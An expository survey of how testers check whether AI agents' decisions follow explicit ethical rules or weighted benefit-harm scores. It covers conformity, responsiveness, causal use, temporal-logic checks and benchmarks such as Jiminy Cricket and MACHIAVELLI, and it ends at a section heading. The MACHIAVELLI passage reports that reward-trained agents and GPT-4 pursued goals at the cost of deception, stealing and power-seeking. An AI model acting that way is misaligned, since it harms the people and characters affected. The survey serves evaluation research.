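# Testing whether AI agents' decisions reflect explicit ethical rules and weighted criteria

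## What is tested, and what "built in" could mean

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. One of its methods is to place a program in an artificial world, confront it with moral choices and record what it does. The tester writes down beforehand what counts as a good choice, which can be a rule (stay out of this area) or a sum in which benefits count for an option and harms count against it. Checking whether the record agrees with the rule or sum is fairly easy, but it is much harder to find out whether the rule or sum had anything to do with the choice. Calling an agent's ethics "built in" does not settle this, because the phrase covers several different arrangements.

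### A vehicle with one trip

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions that change what happens next. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, repeat a less demanding textbook definition: an agent maps percepts (whatever its sensors deliver) to actions. Philosophers often require more. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, cite a definition that requires intentional mental states, note that it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent, and prefer the term "ethical machines". The less demanding sense is enough for testing, which requires only something that could have chosen differently in a different situation, whether or not it has a mind.

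A simulated environment is an artificial world with defined states, available actions and consequences, in which the tester can record every choice. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) uses a very small one based on Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. An agent's state consists of whether it is alive, how much food it has, and whether it is summer or winter. In summer the agent works or plays. In winter an agent that played has to ask for food, while an agent that worked can feast on its surplus or give it away. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "work in summer, and give when another agent asks". A single observed choice is consistent with many policies. An agent seen working one summer might work every summer, or only when it has no food.

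The following case is small enough to check by hand. A relief vehicle has fuel for one trip, and its operators have promised that trip to 4 people. There are three options.

| Option | People served | Promise to the 4 | Closed zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 4 | kept | stays out |
| SWITCH | 7 | broken | stays out |
| CROSS | 9 | broken | enters |

The tester has two criteria. One is an ethical rule, a written requirement or prohibition that an observer can check as kept or broken, whatever good the act does: "never enter the closed zone". The other is a score:

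score = people served − *w* × *b*

Here *b* is 1 if the vehicle breaks the promise and 0 if it keeps it. The weight *w* is how much a broken promise counts, measured in people served, and the tester can set it to any value.

The case is unrealistic in that the vehicle is given every consequence with certainty, each person counts the same, and nobody asks why the zone is closed. These simplifications are useful in a test because the rule and the score each assign a definite verdict to every option, so a departure from the verdict can be attributed to the agent.

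### Rules and sums

The rule and the score stand for two old families of ethical theory. Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it conforms to a set of rules, whatever the consequences. Consequentialism judges choices "solely by the states of affairs they bring about", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* puts it. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, whose classic defenders, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, measured states of affairs by the happiness of everyone affected.

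A deontologist who accepts the zone rule rejects CROSS without looking at the number 9. A rule is a hard constraint when a program treats it this way, removing options that break it regardless of their benefits. The score, by contrast, has no term for the closed zone, so it reflects only that CROSS serves the most people and breaks a promise.

A score that penalises broken promises can still be consequentialist, though it may not count as classical utilitarianism, since keeping promises is a stock example of a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a theory can recognise several kinds of good and remain consequentialist, as long as an act is right only insofar as it maximises them. A large enough gain elsewhere in the score can justify breaking a promise, which would not be possible if the tester had written "never break a promise" as a second rule. The two families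 therefore differ in how a consideration enters the decision, and the same consideration can enter either way.

Existing simulations show this with hazards. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, describe a rescue vehicle on a grid with victims, deadlines and dangerous cells. Their utilitarian agent subtracts hazard exposure as a cost from a total in which each rescue earns 100 points. Their deontic agent prefers any state outside a dangerous cell to an otherwise equivalent state inside one. (That is gentler than a hard constraint, since it only ranks states that are equal in other respects.)

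In such sums, the designers write their moral judgements as numbers. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher give the safety of road users 10 points and respect for traffic rules 9. In one of their examples, a pedestrian hurries across the road while a car has a green light, and the system recommends braking because safety outweighs the traffic rules by one point. If the traffic rules had 11 points, it would recommend driving on.

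Utilitarians have also never required the person acting to calculate utility. Bench-Capon quotes Bentham's remark that nobody should expect the calculation before every moral judgement, and reads the principle as a standard for judging actions rather than a procedure for choosing them. An agent could therefore satisfy a utilitarian standard perfectly without ever doing the calculation, so a tester who finds that it meets the standard still doesn't know what produced its choices.

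### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Descriptions of how ethics gets into a machine usually start with a scheme that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) restates its four categories. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that must check that funds are available and pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out a resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, like a normal adult human. The tests discussed here do not depend on whether an agent belongs to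 this fourth category.

Moor says explicit agents act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", which echoes Kant's contrast between acting from duty and acting in accordance with it. In the relief example, a designer might implement implicit ethics by deleting every road into the closed zone from the vehicle's map. The vehicle would never enter the zone, but nothing in it would correspond to a prohibition. Another designer might store the prohibition as a rule and have the vehicle check each route against it, which comes closer to explicit ethics. The two vehicles could produce exactly the same record on these three options.

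Moor was not entirely firm about the line between explicit and implicit agents. In the 2007 text, an explicit agent will "have, or at least act as if it had," general principles, and may sometimes differ from an implicit agent only in degree. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a shorter version from 2009, leaves out both qualifications. The omission matters because a record of behaviour can show that an agent is explicit only if acting as if it had principles is enough.

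Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, argue that Moor's distinction requires an examiner to look at the machine's internal logic, which they think makes the distinction useless for regulating complex and opaque systems. They propose a test that an outside observer can apply, with two conditions. A theory of which actions are ethical must predict the agent's behaviour better than any known rival, and the observer must be unable to guarantee that the agent will always choose one of those actions. They also hold that a machine that merely maximises numbers supplied to it is an implicit agent, however well it calculates.

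The second condition gives odd results here. Suppose an engineer proves that the relief vehicle checks every route against the zone rule and always obeys it. The rule then governs every route, yet the vehicle does not qualify as explicit because it is too predictable. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues want to capture autonomy, with legal liability in mind. That is reasonable, but it is separate from whether a criterion is used in a decision.

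Researchers also disagree on how to apply the labels. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, a module that checks proposed uses of lethal force against the laws of war. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, survey only systems that are explicit in Moor's sense, starting with Arkin's governor. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues (2018) give an unmanned vehicle with the same governor as an example of an implicit agent. Alves and colleagues call their traffic agent explicit although it compares numbers from a table. Nallur and colleagues observe that no formal or semi-formal property defines Moor's categories, and these cases support that observation. Bench-Capon avoids the dispute by asking only for "weakly" ethical agents, which behave well while the ethics belongs to their designer.

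### A governor, or ethics throughout

A later distinction is more useful to a tester because it concerns where the ethics sits in the machine rather than how much the machine understands. Alves and colleagues summarise it, drawing on Nallur and colleagues. In a governor-module system, the ethics sits in a sub-system or constrains what the rest of the system does. In a global ethical system, ethical reasoning is part of all the system's reasoning, and every decision counts as an ethical one. Louise Dennis, who co-wrote both papers, treats the choice as partly an engineering question. She says some settings need ethical reasoning to inform every decision, while in others a governor with transparent rules may be enough.

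This cuts across Moor's scheme. Alves and colleagues describe their own design as explicit and governor-style at once.

The phrase "built in" can also describe different designs. Moor uses it for the cash machine, whose designers had honest payment in mind. A manufacturer could use it for a governor installed in the vehicle at the factory. It is clearer to reserve the term *built-in criterion* for an ethical consideration that the agent uses to form and compare its options, before it chooses an action. A *filter* is a separate component that checks an action already chosen and can block or replace it. Suppose the relief vehicle's planner considers only the number of people served. It picks CROSS, a filter blocks it, and the vehicle takes the planner's next choice, SWITCH. Another planner drops CROSS at the outset because of the zone rule, compares the two remaining options and picks SWITCH,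 so an observer sees the same trip in both cases.

Designers' descriptions do not always settle which arrangement a system has. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues contrast their approach with moral reasoning as a standalone module, but their deontic agent works much like a filter. It starts from a plan for the assigned task and replaces the next step when an alternative leads to a preferable state.

### Three claims a test may support

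The weakest claim is conformity, which means that the agent's choices match what the criterion recommends. If the relief vehicle makes a hundred trips and never enters the closed zone, it conforms to the rule. So do a vehicle that always chooses KEEP and the one with the doctored map. Ordinary incentives can also produce conformity. In the rescue grid of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, entering a dangerous cell takes extra time and counts as a norm violation, so an agent with no norms might stay out just to save time. Most ethics benchmarks measure something like conformity, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls moral performance, the production of acceptable outputs for whatever reason.

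Responsiveness is the stronger claim that the agent's choices change as predicted when the criterion or a morally relevant fact changes. The tester writes down which choices should change and which should stay the same, then opens the zone, releases the operators from their promise or alters *w*. A vehicle that always picks KEEP can match a particular criterion, but it fails this test because its choices don't change when the criterion does. Responsiveness does not establish how the change leads to the choice. The vehicle might contain a list of ready-made answers, one for each value of *w* that the tester was likely to try. Or the tester might have changed the settings of a filter while the planner worked exactly as before.

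Causal use is the claim that the criterion is represented in the agent and helps to produce the decision. Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort accounts of representation in brains and machines by whether information is merely present, is present in a form the system could use, or is actually used in later processing. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly argues that a system can carry a great deal of information about a feature of its surroundings without any internal state that represents the feature in a way that matters to its processing. For example, the relief vehicle's memory might hold a number under the name "promise weight" that the route planner never reads. A tester can check for this in an ordinary program by reading the code, but a trained neural network has no such line to look up, so the tester has to find the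 representation and then show that the decision depends on it.

The answer can also depend on what counts as the agent. In the example where the vehicle's filter blocked CROSS, the zone rule is represented in the vehicle as a whole and helped to produce the trip, but it had no part in the planner's decision. A report of causal use therefore has to name the system it is about. Even for the whole vehicle, causal use would not show that the rule was a built-in criterion.

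Each claim is stronger than the one before because it rules out explanations that the earlier one allows, but meeting a stronger claim does not mean the agent behaves better. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues imagine a person who is bad at arithmetic, tries to apply utilitarian principles and always reaches the wrong decision. They still count this person as an explicit utilitarian. Similarly, a relief vehicle could apply the promise weight on every trip but get the subtraction wrong. It would do badly on a test of conformity even though the weight influenced every choice it made.

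## Checking decisions against explicit ethical rules

The rule "never enter the closed zone" is clear enough to a driver but too vague for a program to check. Before the run, the tester has to decide whether one wheel over the boundary counts as entering, and whether a vehicle that was already inside when the zone closed breaks the rule. Afterwards, it is too easy to pick the answer that gives the hoped-for verdict.

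### From a sentence to a check

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, separate the ethical part of this job from the factual part. They start with an action plan of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". Applying an ethical principle to the plan yields a *test proposition*, a statement about the world that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Observation can settle whether the test proposition is true, but not whether the principle is a good one. For the relief vehicle, the test proposition is "this route has no point inside the boundary", which can be checked with a map alone.

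To check whether a vehicle obeyed a rule to stay out of a zone, a tester needs the zone's boundary and the vehicle's position at each moment. The tester then writes the rule as a condition on something the simulator records, either a state ("the position is not inside the boundary") or an action ("do not turn onto the gate road"). The two conditions can give different results. For example, a vehicle that turns onto the gate road but breaks down before the boundary violates only the condition on actions. Other rules, such as "after entering the zone, report it before the next delivery", can only be checked against the whole sequence of events.

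Testers mostly write rules about sequences in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it the dominant language for specifying what language-model agents may do. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) applies it to a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot, with rules such as "always: no human is injured". A standard procedure turns each formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the record one step at a time and stores only the information needed to check the rule. The automaton for the zone rule needs two states, "no breach so far" and "breached".

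Suppose the simulator logs the relief vehicle's position at each stage of each option:

| Option | Logged positions | Zone rule |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | depot, ford, village | kept |
| SWITCH | depot, bridge, town | kept |
| CROSS | depot, gate, closed zone, camp | broken at the third position |

The rule removes CROSS and leaves KEEP and SWITCH tied, so a vehicle that picks either one conforms.

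The form of a rule also determines when a checker can tell whether it was followed. A vehicle can break "never enter" halfway through a run, but nobody can confirm that it kept the rule until the run ends. It can satisfy "eventually report" early, but can only fail that rule at the end. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which checks the recorded tool calls of language-model agents, defers "eventually" rules to the end of the run for this reason. The paper also illustrates why the sequence of calls matters, with two agents that give the same correct answer to a question about some code. A check on the final answer passes both, even though one agent searched and read the relevant file before answering and the other looked nothing up.

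These checks work only if the log contains the relevant facts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from three existing collections through a temporal-logic checker. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so rules about earlier events were reduced to flagging risky types of action. For example, "make no payment without prior approval" would become "flag every payment". The problem is worse when the rule is written after the record. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), one language model condenses each stored run into a short ledger of facts before anyone supplies a rule, and another model checks later rules against the ledger. Any fact the first model omits is unavailable to all of those checks.

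### Planning under a pass-or-fail principle

A planner can apply the same kind of condition before the agent acts. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, state the problem in one line:

maximise *V*(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

*V*(π) is the expected value of following policy π, counting only the agent's task. The moral principle ρ returns true or false for each policy. Any information ρ needs, such as a list of forbidden places, is stored in a separate "ethical context", so the designer never has to trade ethics against task reward in a single number.

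In the relief case a policy is a single choice, and *V* can be the number of people served. With CROSS and its 9 people ruled out, the vehicle picks SWITCH, which serves 7. Svegliato and colleagues call the resulting loss the *price of morality*, defined as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and that of the best permitted policy. Here it is 9 − 7 = 2 people. If the tester adds "never break a promise" as a second rule, only KEEP passes, with 4 people served, and the loss rises to 5. If a third rule demands that the vehicle serve at least 5 people, no choice passes. Svegliato and colleagues call such a problem "unrealizable" and advise the developer to reconsider the system.

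They encode deliberately simplified versions of three ethical theories this way. Their version of divine command theory uses forbidden states. A policy passes only if every action it selects has zero probability of leading to one, so even a one-in-a-million chance makes it fail. In the sample code for their software library, on the npm page for *morality*, the divine commands are just the grid cells 0, 4 and 10.

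Each neglect of a duty carries a penalty, and a policy passes if its expected total penalty stays within a tolerance. A tester could encode a duty to help by penalising every state in which a vehicle has driven past a stranded person. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy with a small chance of a very serious neglect can still pass. For virtue ethics, each action must match one a moral exemplar took in the same state.

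Svegliato and colleagues tried these principles on a simulated self-driving car making three trips across a small city. Without the principles, the car took the shortest route at high speed. The table gives the "price of morality", the value lost by following the principles, as a percentage of the value achieved without them. Value here reflects travel time.

| What the principle required | Price over the three trips |
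|---|---|
| No high speed | 15–20% |
| No high speed, and no normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21–28% |
| Duties of smooth and careful driving, low tolerance | 16–24% |
| The same duties, high tolerance | 7–19% |
| Match cautious example drives | 21–28% |
| Match examples that also avoid highways and crowded places | 30–94% |

The longer list of prohibitions and the cautious examples have exactly the same price on all three trips, so a tester can't use these prices to tell whether an agent is following commands or imitating a good driver.

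They also asked seven planning and robotics experts to impose the same requirements in two ways, by altering the car's reward and filling in the duties framework. Using the framework, every expert produced an optimal policy that met the requirements, in 24 minutes on average. Altering the reward took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies were either too slow or broke the requirements. The difference is striking for such a small study, but one of the requirements was a limit on expected violations, which is exactly what the duties framework lets a developer specify. The guarantee of an optimal permitted policy also depends on a full model of the world. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study an agent that improves its policy step by step under a rule, and prove only that it reaches a local maximum.

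### Principles about a moral community

Many ethical principles concern what an action does to particular others, but a list of forbidden cells contains no information about them. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) extends the method to these principles. The moral community is the set of agents whose welfare counts. The ethical context must also include a model of the members that covers the situations they may be in, how well off they are in each and, for some principles, how the agent's actions affect them.

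A policy passes their Golden Rule principle if none of its actions lowers any member's expected value by more than a tolerance. Their act-utilitarian principle requires each action to come within the tolerance of the best achievable total. If each person served by the relief vehicle adds 1 to the total, only CROSS passes at tolerance 0, SWITCH also passes at 2, and KEEP at 5. The third principle adapts John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that one should choose without knowing one's own position. The designer picks some facts to ignore, such as which lane a car is in. A policy passes if the agent's prospects are always within the tolerance of those of another agent whose situation differs only in those facts.

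The principles were compared on a road where two lanes merge into one. A car with right of way can continue or let another car in, and a car whose decisions depend only on its own task always continues.

| Principle | No policy passes | Always lets others in | Depends on the state | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-utilitarian | never | tolerance below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | 3.8 and above |
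| Golden Rule | never | never | below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | below 0.5 | never | never | 0.5 and above |
| Veil of ignorance (lane ignored) | below 1.69 | never | never | 1.69 and above |

The last row should worry anyone who plans to report that a car "complies with the veil of ignorance". Among policies without random choices, the principle either rules out everything or produces the behaviour of a car with no ethics at all. (Nashed and colleagues see some benefit in the first outcome, since it forces designers to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution.)

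They also replaced the car's model of how its actions affect others with one that treated all effects as equally likely. The utilitarian car then always continued, even at tolerance 0. It still complied with its principle because, according to its model, letting someone in would benefit nobody. A check like this is therefore reliable only when the facts supplied to it are accurate.

### One norm as a ban and as a cost

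So far the principle has been a condition that a policy either meets or fails. A designer could also express it as a penalty. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (Jones and Wray, 2024) does both with one norm, "avoid entering a cell occupied by a person", for a robot patrolling the edge of a simulated warehouse.

The robot plans with A*, a search method that extends possible routes cell by cell, starting with the one with the lowest cost. For the ban, Jones and Wray made the search skip any cell with a person in it. For the cost, they kept the cell available but added a number *c* to the cost of entering it. In their simplest illustration, walking around someone has a cost of 4 and walking through has a cost of 2 + *c*, so the robot goes around once *c* exceeds 2. On a full patrol, the threshold depends on the layout, and it was 4 where detours were easy and 8 where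 they were long.

In the harder layout, a patrol that avoids everybody takes 30 moves. If the robot is allowed that many, it goes around people under either the ban or a cost of 9, so an observer can't tell the two apart. Jones and Wray then allowed too few moves for the detour. The robot with the ban found no acceptable plan and stayed where it was, while the robot with the cost walked through people and finished its patrol. They then gave the first robot a fallback that lets it disturb one more person whenever no plan exists, and it finished too. The fallback added an exception for necessity that the rule's original wording didn't mention.

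### What to count

In the results of that experiment, the robot that never moved is marked "true" under "people are avoided", with an asterisk. The entry is correct, but if a test only counts violations, an agent can get a perfect score by doing nothing. Dividing the number of violations by the number of opportunities to commit them helps, but it can reverse the ranking of two agents.

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
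|---|---|---|
| Trips | 100 | 100 |
| Trips on which the zone offered a shortcut | 50 | 4 |
| Entries into the zone | 5 | 3 |
| Entries per trip | 5% | 3% |
| Entries per available shortcut | 10% | 75% |

B has fewer entries, but A has the lower rate per shortcut. If the tester counts every trip as an opportunity, B has the lower rate too, so a rate means little until the tester defines the denominator. The right measure depends on the question. People living in the zone care about the number of entries. An operator thinking of moving B to A's district should look at the rate per shortcut, which predicts 37 or 38 entries there, though four opportunities are little evidence for any prediction. Weighting entries by severity can change the order again. If A only clipped the edge of the zone each time (1 point per entry) and B drove through the middle (3 points per entry), A has 5 points and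 B has 9.

Scoring systems also differ on repeated breaches. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small worlds based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert or block a runaway trolley but harms someone else by doing so. An agent that breaks a prohibition such as "do not push anyone" is penalized only for the first breach in each episode. The penalty for harm, however, is proportional to the number of people harmed: if 3 people out of a possible 5 come to harm, the agent receives three-fifths of the maximum penalty.

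If every road runs through the zone, counting violations penalizes the vehicle for entering it even though it had no alternative. A similar problem arises in planning. When an agent cannot keep all its rules, every policy has zero probability of keeping them all, so the policies tie. Kasenberg and Scheutz address this by letting the agent temporarily suspend a rule for a penalty equal to the rule's weight. The weights were 1 for clean rooms, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for not letting a human be injured. The agent then looks for the set of suspensions with the lowest total penalty. A tester can use the same calculation as a benchmark and penalize the agent only for violations beyond the unavoidable minimum.

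*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) considers whether an agent should be penalized for breaking a rule when a breach is unavoidable. It gives the example of a driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, and says there is no reason to punish the speeding. In other conflicts, it suggests, a smaller penalty may be useful because it encourages the agent to avoid situations where its rules conflict.

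The same work points to a problem with contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that apply once an agent has breached another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, ought to place an order. A plain violation penalty treats an agent that orders more medicine the same as one that does nothing, since both failed to keep the cabinet full. Testing such a duty requires an artificial setup, because a well-behaved agent never gets into the situation where it applies. The 2024 study forced a simulated drone into a breach and checked the obligation from there.

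Conflicting rules also need an order of priority. Rosen and colleagues rank them strictly and choose weights large enough to preserve that order. With two rules and a resolution of 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1. Reducing the chance of a push by one percentage point is worth 2, more than the lower rule can contribute. They acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent dilemmas between rules of equal force.

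The ranking can give a high score to an agent that acts at random. In a scenario that added pushing and self-sacrifice, a random agent scored 0.955 out of 1, ahead of the 0.849 scored by a method designed to respect constraints. The rule against pushing dominates the total, and random movement probably seldom pushes anyone. The scores seem more sensible in the standard switch scenario, where an agent trained only on task reward scored 0.037 and one whose training reward also included the moral cost scored 0.935.

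### Text games with moral labels

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that grid worlds support only narrow ethical questions and recommends text-based games as a richer alternative. Two collections from the early 2020s supplied most of the material. The agents originally built for them are outdated, but researchers still use their labels.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) presents Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark built from 25 text adventures by the 1980s company Infocom. Student annotators spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally significant event. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and a degree from 1 to 3. Murder is 3, theft is 2 and attempted theft is 1. An act with any bad aspect counts as bad, even if something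 else could outweigh it, so a theft that the plot requires still counts. The main score adds up the degrees of all bad acts towards others, so two thefts score worse than one murder, although the degrees were only meant to rank acts.

These games produced a real example of the reversal shown in the table of vehicles. Scripts by human experts, which finish each game, scored 14.12 for immorality. CALM, a learning agent that used the small language model GPT-2 to suggest actions, scored 3.13 but completed under 4% of a game on average. Per percentage point of progress, however, CALM scored higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.14 for the experts. Hendrycks and colleagues then penalised actions that a separate classifier labelled immoral, and CALM's score fell to 1.90 with almost no loss of progress. They report this as a 64% reduction, but the averages in their table give 39%.

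In the expert scripts, 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral, so a game's score is a poor guide to moral conduct.

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is larger. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*). The labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing and killing, along with power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being. The violation score is the number of scenes in which the agent commits a violation, so an agent that lasts longer has more chances to add to it. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that in the original study, agents trained purely for reward achieved the most goals and behaved least ethically, and that GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically.

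Mujtaba and colleagues reran the comparison on ten of the games while developing a way to steer agents during play. On a scale where a random agent's violations equal 100, an agent trained for reward scored 162 and earned about two and a half times as many points as the random agent. An agent using LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, scored 104, or 97 with an ethical statement in its prompt. It earned barely more points than the random agent, so its violation score may mostly reflect near-random play.

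Other researchers have used the labels for different purposes. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) uses Jiminy Cricket to study agents with assigned personality traits, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses MACHIAVELLI's labels to study what a small language model would have chosen in altered circumstances. *DecodingTrust* (2023) has GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 classify scenes from Jiminy Cricket as good, bad or neutral. A model can do well on this task by recognising a theft, even if it would steal when playing the game.

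## Weighing benefits and harms with adjustable weights

The zone rule leaves KEEP and SWITCH tied. To choose between them, the relief vehicle has to set three more people served against a broken promise, and the usual method is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* measures how an option does on one consideration, and each *w* sets how much that consideration counts. Harms are subtracted. If the considerations cover the benefits and harms to everyone affected, the total is a utilitarian score. The vehicle's formula, people served − *w* × *b*, is one such sum, with a weight of 1 on people served.

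An agent can use such a sum to choose, and a tester can use one to rate the choice. The two sets of weights need not agree. Suppose the vehicle chooses with a promise weight of 2 and picks SWITCH, while the tester rates with a weight of 5 and marks it down. If the tester then lowers the rating weight to 2, the vehicle's mark improves although nothing about the vehicle has changed. A claim that an agent "did better after we adjusted the weights" means little until the tester says whose weights they were. (Engineers also call the numbers inside a neural network weights, but those are a separate matter.)

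### Sweeping the promise weight

With CROSS ruled out, the scores are easy to work out by hand.

| Promise weight *w* | KEEP | SWITCH | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | SWITCH |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | SWITCH |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | KEEP |
| 10 | 4 | −3 | KEEP |

The tipping point is the weight at which the two scores are equal. Here 7 − *w* = 4, so it is 3.

In a sweep, the tester repeats the same case, raising *w* a little each time. A vehicle that uses the weight should pick SWITCH at every value below 3 and KEEP at every value above it. If its choices have a random element, the share of KEEP choices should climb from near 0 to near 1, passing one half at about 3. If that share stays flat, either the vehicle ignores the weight or the sweep stopped too early. If the vehicle changes to KEEP at 5 instead, where KEEP overtakes the forbidden option CROSS (9 − *w* = 4), this suggests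 that it compares KEEP with CROSS and swaps in SWITCH afterwards.

A vehicle with a list of ready-made answers could pass a single sweep, so the tester should also change the facts. If SWITCH would serve *n* people, the tipping point is *n* − 4. With 10 people the tipping point should therefore move to 6, but the vehicle with the list would still change its decision at 3.

A sweep also needs values near the tipping point. Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, rewarded agents in one of the Jiminy Cricket games with α × progress + β × morality, but mostly tried extreme settings, using 100,000 to represent an infinite weight. Most of the agents at those settings got stuck in loops. An agent that ignored morality completed about 7% of the game, and agents with a moral weight of 10 never completed more than 3%. These results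 show that a very large weight can stop an agent from doing anything useful, but not where between 0 and 10 the trade-off begins.

### Units and ranges

A promise weight of 3 means that one broken promise counts as much as three people served. If the vehicle's software records people in hundreds, the figures are 0.04 for KEEP and 0.07 for SWITCH, and the tipping point drops to 0.03. A weight of 2 now produces KEEP instead of SWITCH, even though nobody's view of promises has changed.

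The standard remedy is to put every consideration on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) before weighting it. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) describe this convention in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* and call the weights "scaling constants". The term is a useful warning that a weight depends on where the ends of the scale are, because the weight is a judgement about the whole distance from worst to best.

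If the relief vehicle's software rescales people served using the options it currently has, the order of its steps can determine whether it keeps its promise. When the zone rule removes CROSS first, the range runs from 4 to 7, so KEEP gets 0 and SWITCH gets 1. At a promise weight of 0.8, SWITCH wins with a score of 0.2. When the software rescales before applying the zone rule, the range runs from 4 to 9 and SWITCH gets only 0.6. Its score falls to −0.2, and KEEP wins. The vehicle stays out of the zone in both cases. Fixing the ends of the scale in advance prevents the order of the steps from changing the choice.

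Akay and colleagues want weights that a military simulation can compute without a commander's input on every scenario. They start from the idea that a consideration matters more to a decision if it varies more. Their example is casualties that remain high in every scenario, which should then get less weight. This makes some sense, because a consideration on which all the options are equal can't affect the choice, whatever its weight. But such weights would be alarming as a measure of moral importance, since casualties would get a low weight just when somebody finds an option that saves lives. Akay and colleagues accept that variation and moral importance differ, and assume that the decision-maker has already built moral importance into the scales.

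Another problem is that Akay and colleagues' simplest formula gives the most weight to attributes with similar variance under every course of action, although they say such attributes should not weigh heavily. For each attribute, the formula takes the variance of the results under each course of action, converts these variances into shares of their total, and sets the weight in proportion to the entropy of the shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. With two attributes and two courses of action, if one attribute has equal variances and the other has variances in the ratio 9 to 1, their entropies are 1 and about 0.47, and the first gets 68% of the weight.

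### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose three options score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two criteria, and the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*. The totals are 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). For any *w*, at least one of the extreme options totals 5 or more, so the middle option never wins, even though neither extreme beats it on both criteria. If the middle option scored (6, 6) instead, it would win for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

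The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme options for this reason, and calls them problematic when the shape of the trade-off isn't known beforehand. On a graph of the options, a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the shape formed by stretching a string around them, and (4, 4) lies inside that shape. Tossing a coin between the extremes would also beat (4, 4) on average, with a score of 5 on each criterion. That would be a good reason to ignore the middle option if the agent faced the same choice a thousand times, but it is a worse reason if there is only one delivery and the criteria are the welfare of two villages.

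Other formulas can select the compromise. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the Chebyshev formula alongside the weighted sum. The Chebyshev formula measures how far an option falls short of an ideal point on each criterion, multiplies each shortfall by that criterion's weight, and takes the largest result as the option's score. The option with the lowest score is best. With (10, 10) as the ideal and equal weights, both extremes score 5 and the compromise scores 3, so the compromise wins, as it does for any weight between 0.375 and 0.625.

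One drawback of the Chebyshev formula is that somebody has to supply the ideal point. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that allocate resources, reports that a smoothed version of the formula performed most robustly on trade-offs of this shape, but its agents had to estimate the ideal point as they went along. The weights also become harder to interpret. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning routes for robots, calls the link between weights and the resulting trade-off "opaque" for a formula in this family.

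If an agent uses a plain weighted sum, its choice will switch abruptly from (10, 0) to (0, 10) as a tester moves the weight past 0.5. This switch does not show that the agent is a fanatic. If an agent picks (4, 4), either it made an error or it did not use a weighted sum of those two criteria.

### Strict priority

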